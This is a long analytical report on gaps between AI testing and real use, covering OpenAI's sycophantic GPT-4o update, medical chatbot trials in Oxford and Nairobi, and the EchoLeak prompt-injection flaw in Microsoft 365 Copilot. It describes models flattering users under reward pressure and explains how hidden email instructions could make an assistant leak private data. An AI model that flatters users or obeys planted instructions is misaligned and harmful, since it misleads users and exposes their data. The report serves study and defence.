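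The last check was an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Of the several candidate versions it had tried on users, people preferred the replies of the one it released, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

### Why users liked it

An A/B test can compare two versions only on what the company records. OpenAI recorded approval and return visits, and flattery can raise both.

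Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. In both this experiment and one with imagined conflicts, people who got a sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again about 13% higher than those who got the other chatbot.

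Much of the harm therefore falls on people outside the test. If ChatGPT persuades a man that he doesn't owe his sister an apology, he may well give the response a thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate it.

A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely what people like. If 55% of users prefer the flattering version, 100 comparisons will estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, and 10,000 will estimate it to within about one.

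### How the training went wrong

OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text and on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the training system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers set the weight of each signal.

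The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that, although each change had looked beneficial by itself, together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

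An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks a model about a bad business plan, and the model can reply frankly or flatter the user. Before the update, the frank reply scores 5 points higher, mostly because of the main reward signal. Suppose the trained model flatters with probability 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the frank reply's lead in points. This is a common simplification of how reinforcement learning turns scores into behaviour. Each of three changes reduces the lead by 2 points.

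| Changes included | Frank reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 3 | 4.7% |
| Any two | 1 | 27% |
| All three | −1 | 73% |

Engineers who test the changes one at a time see each one raise the share of flattering replies by about four percentage points. Adding up these increases, they would expect roughly 13% flattering replies from the combined model, but they would get 73%. The share barely changes while the frank reply scores well above the flattering one, then rises quickly once the two scores are close.

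OpenAI evaluated the combined model, so testing the parts separately cannot fully explain why the problem was missed. In the example, twenty questions about bad business plans would expose the problem if someone counted the flattering replies.

It is less clear how much the thumbs data was to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed it because they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether human feedback in general teaches models to flatter, using three collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%, with the rest tied. The gap was about 11 percentage points in the second collection and under 2 in the third. Users often preferred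 agreement when they were right.

This counts against the idea that people simply want flattery. But of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs data, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. The gap there rose to 23 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. A signal that is nearly harmless on average can therefore strongly reward sycophancy in the conversations where sycophancy does damage.

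Memory may have contributed more to sycophancy than OpenAI thought. In May 2025 the company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An offline test that gives the model no information about the user would not detect this effect.

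### Could OpenAI have known?

OpenAI could have found the model's sycophancy before release. It was common enough for users to notice immediately, and grading a few hundred ordinary conversations for flattery would probably have revealed it. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy.

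OpenAI would have had more trouble predicting how people would respond over time. Praise that is pleasant in one reply can become irritating after many, and in its first statement OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company also wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Even in production, a company learns little about harms that it does not look for. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine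 were hospitalized and three died. The update lasted less than a week, so it cannot account for all of these crises, and ChatGPT may not have caused them. Still, they are a reason to worry about the versions that stayed in use.

OpenAI also had a warning before the launch and decided to go ahead. That decision had some merit, because experts' taste can be wrong and a company that lets every hunch stop a release will release very little. Overruling users' preferences because of a feeling among staff would also have been hard to defend.

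The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the model, and the experts were right to doubt that it behaved well, so the two pieces of evidence did not conflict. A week's delay to investigate would have done far less harm than exposing hundreds of millions of people to the fault. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI itself described the launch as "the wrong call".

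### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. In some cases, volunteers would try new versions first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

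OpenAI kept at least some of these promises. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a sycophancy score used as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. If OpenAI graded the test in the same way as the training, this is weaker evidence of improvement, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular grader.

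The more convincing result came from an early A/B test in which OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many sycophantic replies remained.

When OpenAI later made GPT-5 slightly warmer, it announced the change and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, a customer quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" was returning to replies. In October 2025 the company updated the default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards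 for people in distress.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. That same October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI again had mixed evidence when it released an update in August 2026. The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes tests for mental health and emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke the company's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments. It had better grounds for release than in April 2025, because these experiments measured the bad behaviour itself. But conversations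 about self-harm are a small part of traffic, so a limited experiment could miss a modest increase.

### Sycophancy in later models

Outside researchers have also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with simulated users and 20-turn conversations in ChatGPT. The average intensity of sycophancy was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

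Models still give in more often the longer a user argues. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a stubborn user who holds a false belief and offers a new argument at every turn. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of four commercial models, had endorsed the false belief in 25% of cases by the fifth turn and 65% by the twenty-fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97%. Few real users are this persistent, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they show that a five-turn test can miss most of the cases in which a model eventually gives in.

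A model can also improve on a familiar test without becoming less swayed by the user's opinion. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Newer models tended to agree less when the user added "right?" to the end. With GPT-5.6 Luna, agreement fell by 28 percentage points compared with a neutral question, but it rose by 48 points when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking. A company that tested only the first wording could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

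Results can also depend on where a model is tested. Klem and Peters put the same questions to four models through the consumer apps and through the API, the connection that software developers use. Sycophancy was generally more common in the apps, which add their own instructions and features to the model, but there were exceptions. For example, DeepSeek's model told both sides of the same dispute that they were in the right in 82% of cases through the API and in 43% through the app. Yet of 113 studies of sycophancy in a recent review, 96% tested models primarily through the API.

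## Medical chatbots used by real people: the Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, that gave chatbots to members of the public and compared their answers with those of people who used other sources. Most tests of medical knowledge give the model a complete description and mark its answer directly, but a real patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. The question matters in practice because one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys the paper cites.

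### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from hay fever to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists and counted an answer as correct if it named any condition on the merged list.

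The Oxford trial recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each person worked through one or two scenarios, imagining that they had the illness described. They chose which of five options they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and said which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or no chatbot (the control group). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

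### From 95% to about a third

The models were very good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario, but much worse when a participant read the scenario and described it to them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% | – |
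| Participant's final answer, with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Participant's final answer, control group | 47% | no significant difference |

The 47% comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which reported on an earlier version of the study. The published paper reports that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The abstract states only that chatbot users did no better than the control group, but they did clearly worse at naming relevant conditions.

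In about 26 of 100 typical conversations, the model never mentioned a relevant condition that it would have named if given the full scenario. In about 34 others, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer. The second problem was more common, and it is harder to fix by giving a model more medical knowledge.

Some of the drop from 95% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups.

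Even with the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right action in only 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, where random guessing would give 20%. A participant who described every symptom and followed the advice exactly would therefore still often have taken the wrong action. Participants across all four groups chose correctly 43% of the time, and no chatbot made a significant difference. They tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, with or without a chatbot.

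### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones script did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

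The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two participants given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the responses as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but GPT-4o was right to treat that detail as urgent. Its mistake was to reassure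 the first participant without asking how the headache had started.

Participants then had trouble telling which suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Participants had little basis for choosing, and one explained the choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

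The transcripts show that these failures happen, but thirty is too few to tell how common each one is. Some conversations went well. In one, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the participant steered it to the right answer.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

The researchers checked whether two tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. On the 236 questions they selected about the conditions in their scenarios, the models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. These scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of participants who used it got the scenario right. The lack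 of correlation is weaker evidence than these gaps, because some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six).

Experts write exam questions, so the questions contain the findings that matter, in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a problem written this way. The paper proposes test conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger over several turns, so a model has to ask the right questions to do well. This would test for the first loss in the Oxford trial, but a scripted conversation cannot show whether a real patient would act on the answer.

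The second test used simulated patients instead of real people. GPT-4o received a scenario, the same two questions, and instructions to play a patient without medical knowledge. It then consulted one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

The simulation also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble, so a developer could not correct its results by subtracting a constant bias. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship with the human ones, and the relationship was weak for choosing an action. Where simulated users of GPT-4o scored ten points higher on choosing an action, real users scored about three points higher. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either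 all ten of them chose the right action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

Studies outside medicine have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks for AI agents and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and lacked realistic frustration. This created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), testing with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so no single downward adjustment would correct both errors.

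Developers still have good reasons to use simulated patients. The Oxford researchers needed almost eight weeks to collect their data, while a simulation can run overnight after every change to the model. Simulations can catch crude faults, and developers can also replay real conversations instead of inventing users. But money is a poor reason to leave real people out. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, not counting platform fees, staff and the doctors' time. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the senior author, compares testing chatbots with real people to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass.

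### Scripted illnesses and old models

The participants were not ill. They read tidy descriptions of symptoms and had no pain, fear or medical history of their own. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they can feel them, or less clearly because they are frightened. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and also found missing context, as well as leading questions that invite a model to agree. This gives some reason to think that the scripts did not create the problem.

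The trial also differed from everyday chatbot use. The Decoder notes that the models ran through the API rather than a consumer app, and that none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The results may overstate the chatbots' performance in one respect, because the researchers replaced 98 participants whose model had failed to respond.

All three models are now old. Newer ones know more medicine, but these three already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, so the models' lack of knowledge was not what held participants back. Models might help people more if they asked questions more readily and were more willing to state one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models will improve results with real users or merely widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with people.

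Most tests of newer systems have not involved real users. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service to which users can upload their medical records. According to the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, more than 260 doctors helped develop it over two years. Researchers then tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 variations. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that it tended to recommend less urgent care when the user, or a friend or relative mentioned in the message, played down the symptoms, as patients often do. It was also less likely to refer suicidal users to a crisis line when they described a specific plan, even though having such a plan increases the danger.

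The same study found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in both exam-style and patient-style formats and argues that such figures depend partly on the question format. This is a good reason not to treat 51.6% as the failure rate in real emergencies. Neither study had human participants, so neither can show whether people benefit more from these systems now than they did in 2024.

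Other trials are better placed to answer that. In *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed in July 2025, 6,360 people in China used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a smaller trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, began in July 2026 and tries to prevent both losses. One group uses ordinary GPT-4o, and the other uses a version instructed to ask about symptoms first and then list the possible conditions, how likely each is and where to seek care. Both groups use the same model, so any difference should come from the way it talks to people. The trial is expected to enroll 220 participants and finish in July 2027.

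### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

GPT-4o did better when it was used to check clinicians' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the patient's electronic record, GPT-4o checks each part in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

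Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinical officers in 15 clinics and compared almost 40,000 patient visits in early 2025. The tool also ran silently for the other half, so researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records, without knowing which officers had used the tool.

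Korom and colleagues report the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, from which we can calculate the error rates. For diagnosis, they report a 16% reduction, or one fewer error in every 18.1 visits. One error in 18.1 visits is 5.5 percentage points, so the original rate must have been about 35%.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
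|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the tool was available. They judged the notes and never saw the patients. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the gain may reflect better records rather than better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

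Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call.

### Trained users and a redesigned workflow

The two studies measured different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. But both used versions of the same model, so the users and the setting are the most likely reasons for the different outcome.

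A clinical officer supplies much of what the Oxford participants left out. The officer knows which symptoms matter, examines the patient and enters the findings in set fields, and the tool raises a red alert if vital signs such as temperature are missing. The officer also starts with a diagnosis in mind, and judging one objection to their own plan is easier than choosing among two or three unfamiliar conditions.

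Training alone does not explain the result, though. Bean and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model by itself. Penda had a similar experience in 2024 with its first version of AI Consult, which required clinical officers to press a button to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

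Penda therefore changed when and how the advice appeared. At first, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now runs whenever the officer finishes a field. Penda also made the alerts less strict because early versions required more patient history than its clinics usually record.

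When many officers used the tool at once in production, its replies arrived too late to be useful. Testing before launch had missed this problem, and staff discovered it by watching officers at work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

The tool made little difference at first. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others and told each officer how they compared with their peers. That share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. Coaching probably contributed, but the engineers were also fixing the software during that first month, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The extra care also made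 visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

A later trial tested whether patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one. Reviewers again found better notes and more appropriate treatment plans in the AI group.

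The tool helped some patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. But officers often did not follow its advice fully. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%.

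The second loss from the Oxford trial recurred here among trained staff using a carefully designed tool. The later trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may be why so many officers did not follow them.

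## Hidden instructions in real data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In the Oxford and Nairobi studies, most of what the model read came from the person it was helping. An office assistant also reads emails and documents written by other people, including strangers. In June 2025, Aim Security announced a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The company, which named the flaw EchoLeak, said an outsider could have used a single email to make Copilot leak its user's private information.

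### How an office assistant finds its answers

Suppose a buyer at the furniture retailer asks an assistant of this kind what the company agreed with a supplier in Leeds about delivery charges. The language model learned nothing about that agreement in training, so the software around it has to find the relevant documents. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the buyer's work data and adds what it finds to her question, a step the company calls grounding. The model writes a reply from this combined text, and Copilot runs security, privacy and compliance checks on the reply before showing it to her in the app. Answering from retrieved documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

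The work data include emails, files, chats and meetings, according to Microsoft, and Copilot can also draw on the web. It retrieves only what the user already has permission to open.

The model receives the question and the retrieved documents as one long piece of text. A person can tell her manager's request from a sentence in a supplier's email, but a model has only learned to follow instructions and may also follow one in the email. This is called indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instruction. Microsoft (2025) lists webpages, shared documents and the results of software tools as other places where attackers can put instructions. The instructions may be invisible to a person who opens the document.

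Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models don't separate the two as firmly, and separating them completely would make the models less useful. If the buyer tells her assistant to do what Anna asks in an email, the assistant has to take instructions from that email.

A pilot can easily miss this risk. If the retailer tests the assistant on 500 contracts and policies written by its own staff, no number of questions will reveal the problem, because no attacker could add anything to those documents. Even a pilot with twenty real mailboxes may go well only because nobody outside knows about it. After deployment, anyone who can guess an employee's address can send text that the assistant may read. An attacker can email every employee, and only one of those emails has to work.

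### What Aim Security found

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and technology chief, told Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that his team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. The attack they found began with an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. After processing the email, Copilot could collect private information, send it to the attacker and hide where the instructions came from.

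Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, which is all the text it was processing at the time. That included the chat history, documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The context contains much less than the user can open, but Copilot fills it with whatever seems relevant to the user's work, so for someone in payroll it would probably contain salaries.

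Most email attacks depend on persuading someone to open an attachment or follow a link, and companies train their staff not to. With EchoLeak, the user did not have to click anything, because Copilot read the email and the information could then leave automatically. Microsoft explains that, in general, an app that displays a reply may contact an outside server on its own, for example to load a picture, and that this request can carry data.

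Copilot's permission checks would not have prevented the leak. They limited Copilot to what its user could read, but the attacker was directing an assistant that had the user's permissions. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model).

The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores. Microsoft's is 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database's is 7.5 (high). Both scores reflect that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account, special conditions or any help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. They differ mostly because only Microsoft's score treats the flaw in one component as exposing things that another component was supposed to protect. Microsoft's assessment seems better, since Copilot could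 pass on the contents of emails and files.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft completed the patch that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought Microsoft's response was very slow and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it. The fix reached all customers without their having to install anything, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers.

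Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Its disclosure also said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. The flaw probably wasn't exploited, because the attack was new and took a skilled team months to develop, but only Microsoft has the records needed to check. Aim Labs thought organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk, because the default settings left them exposed.

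### Why testing the model alone would not settle it

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) describes the flaw as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An assistant that reads private files and strangers' emails but cannot send anything out may give its user a wrong answer, but the attacker learns nothing. A research assistant that reads the web and can send messages cannot leak private data if it has no access to any.

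The trifecta explains how an injection can steal data, but injections can do other damage. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that emails a malicious link to one of the user's colleagues. The email comes from the user's account, so it passes the usual checks for forged senders. This attack requires outside text and the authority to act, but no private data.

A test of the model can estimate how often it follows planted instructions, but not what happens next, because that depends on the data and tools the application gives the model. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, so the same lapse by the same model may be harmless in one product and critical in another. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack as a chain of several weaknesses. A penetration test of the whole product is more likely to find such a chain than a test of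 the model alone.

Microsoft already knew about this type of attack, since its red team's paper used one as an example. Gruss said Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points along the chain but failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many places to attack.

### Defences and what they cost

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, but they usually restrict what the assistant can do.

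The simplest safeguard is to keep sensitive material away from the assistant. Companies can label files so that Copilot will not summarise them, and can set it to ignore emails from outside. Both measures work even if the model follows every planted instruction, and limiting access also reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes, such as the one that destroyed PocketOS's database. But the buyer asked about a supplier, so an assistant that ignored outside emails might be unable to answer her. Labels also help only if someone has put them on the right files.

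Engineers can instead let the assistant read outside text but mark it as untrusted. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, does this by putting markers before and after the text, inserting a special character throughout it, or converting it into a code that the model can read. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. This reduces successful attacks, but the model still has to apply the rule correctly every time. The three forms differ in how well they protect against attacks and how much they interfere with the model's work on the text.

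Microsoft also runs a classifier, a separate program trained on known attacks, to catch injections before they influence the reply. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages, since an email from the IT department telling staff to change their passwords looks a little like an attack. Microsoft calls finding injections with certainty "still an open research challenge".

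Combining imperfect defences helps, though less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and the model, on its own, follows 3%. If the two fail independently, 0.15% of attacks succeed. But an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets past both, and Aim's attack got past several protections.

Information-flow control gives a stronger separation. The software tracks where each piece of information came from and refuses certain actions if they depend on untrusted text. Microsoft has built a research system like this, called FIDES. But a strict version would also block some of the work people want the assistant to do. If a supplier emailed a new delivery date, the assistant could not update the order by itself, because the date came from outside.

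Restricting outputs closes the channel through which data could leak. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that pictures in replies could leak data, Microsoft blocked that route, and it later did the same for certain untrusted links. Users lose some pictures and links, which matters little when the assistant summarises emails but more when it does research on the web. Engineers also have to find every channel, and an agent that can publish files or send messages has many more. If an outsider can see whether the agent used a particular tool, that alone can reveal a little information.

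The last defence is to ask a person to approve each action. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to send it. Approval works well for actions that are rare and easy to judge. If the retailer's staff had to approve every refund, the assistant would save them much less time, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Even the clinical officers in Nairobi often did not act fully on red alerts. Approval would also have done little against EchoLeak, because the information could leave without any step that looked like sending something.

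None of these defences is enough for an assistant that has to read outside email, search private files and act on what it finds. Microsoft advises developers to assume that prompt injections will happen and to plan how to contain the damage.

### How often injections succeeded in 2026

Developers have begun to publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed. VentureBeat summarises the most detailed figures, which come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The tests covered a restricted coding environment and a graphical interface, where the model operates programs through the screen as a person would.

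| Where the model worked | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The model was the same throughout, so a company that had seen only the coding result would not have known about the risk in the graphical interface. Repeated attempts more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate, from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 78.6% by the eighth, so attacks probably failed almost every time in some test cases and succeeded quickly in others. Even with the safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was above 50%.

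OpenAI published more favourable results for a newer model in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads email. Like other red-team rates, it does not apply to ordinary use, because nearly all real emails contain no attack.

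Anthropic's later models have also improved on some tests. In June, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded less often against Claude Mythos 5 than against any model previously tested on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The developers use different attacks, settings and numbers of attempts, so their percentages can't be used to rank the models.

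A large number of attacks in a test can also be misleading. Microsoft ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to get past an email assistant's defences, and it released over 370,000 prompts. That is more than 400 per person, so many were probably variations on the same idea. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that this repetition can make a red team's results look more impressive than they are. In the research Zorz describes, training on more injection attacks even left agents easier to hijack. Developers should count the different kinds of attack as well as the total.

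### Whether anyone regards the problem as solved

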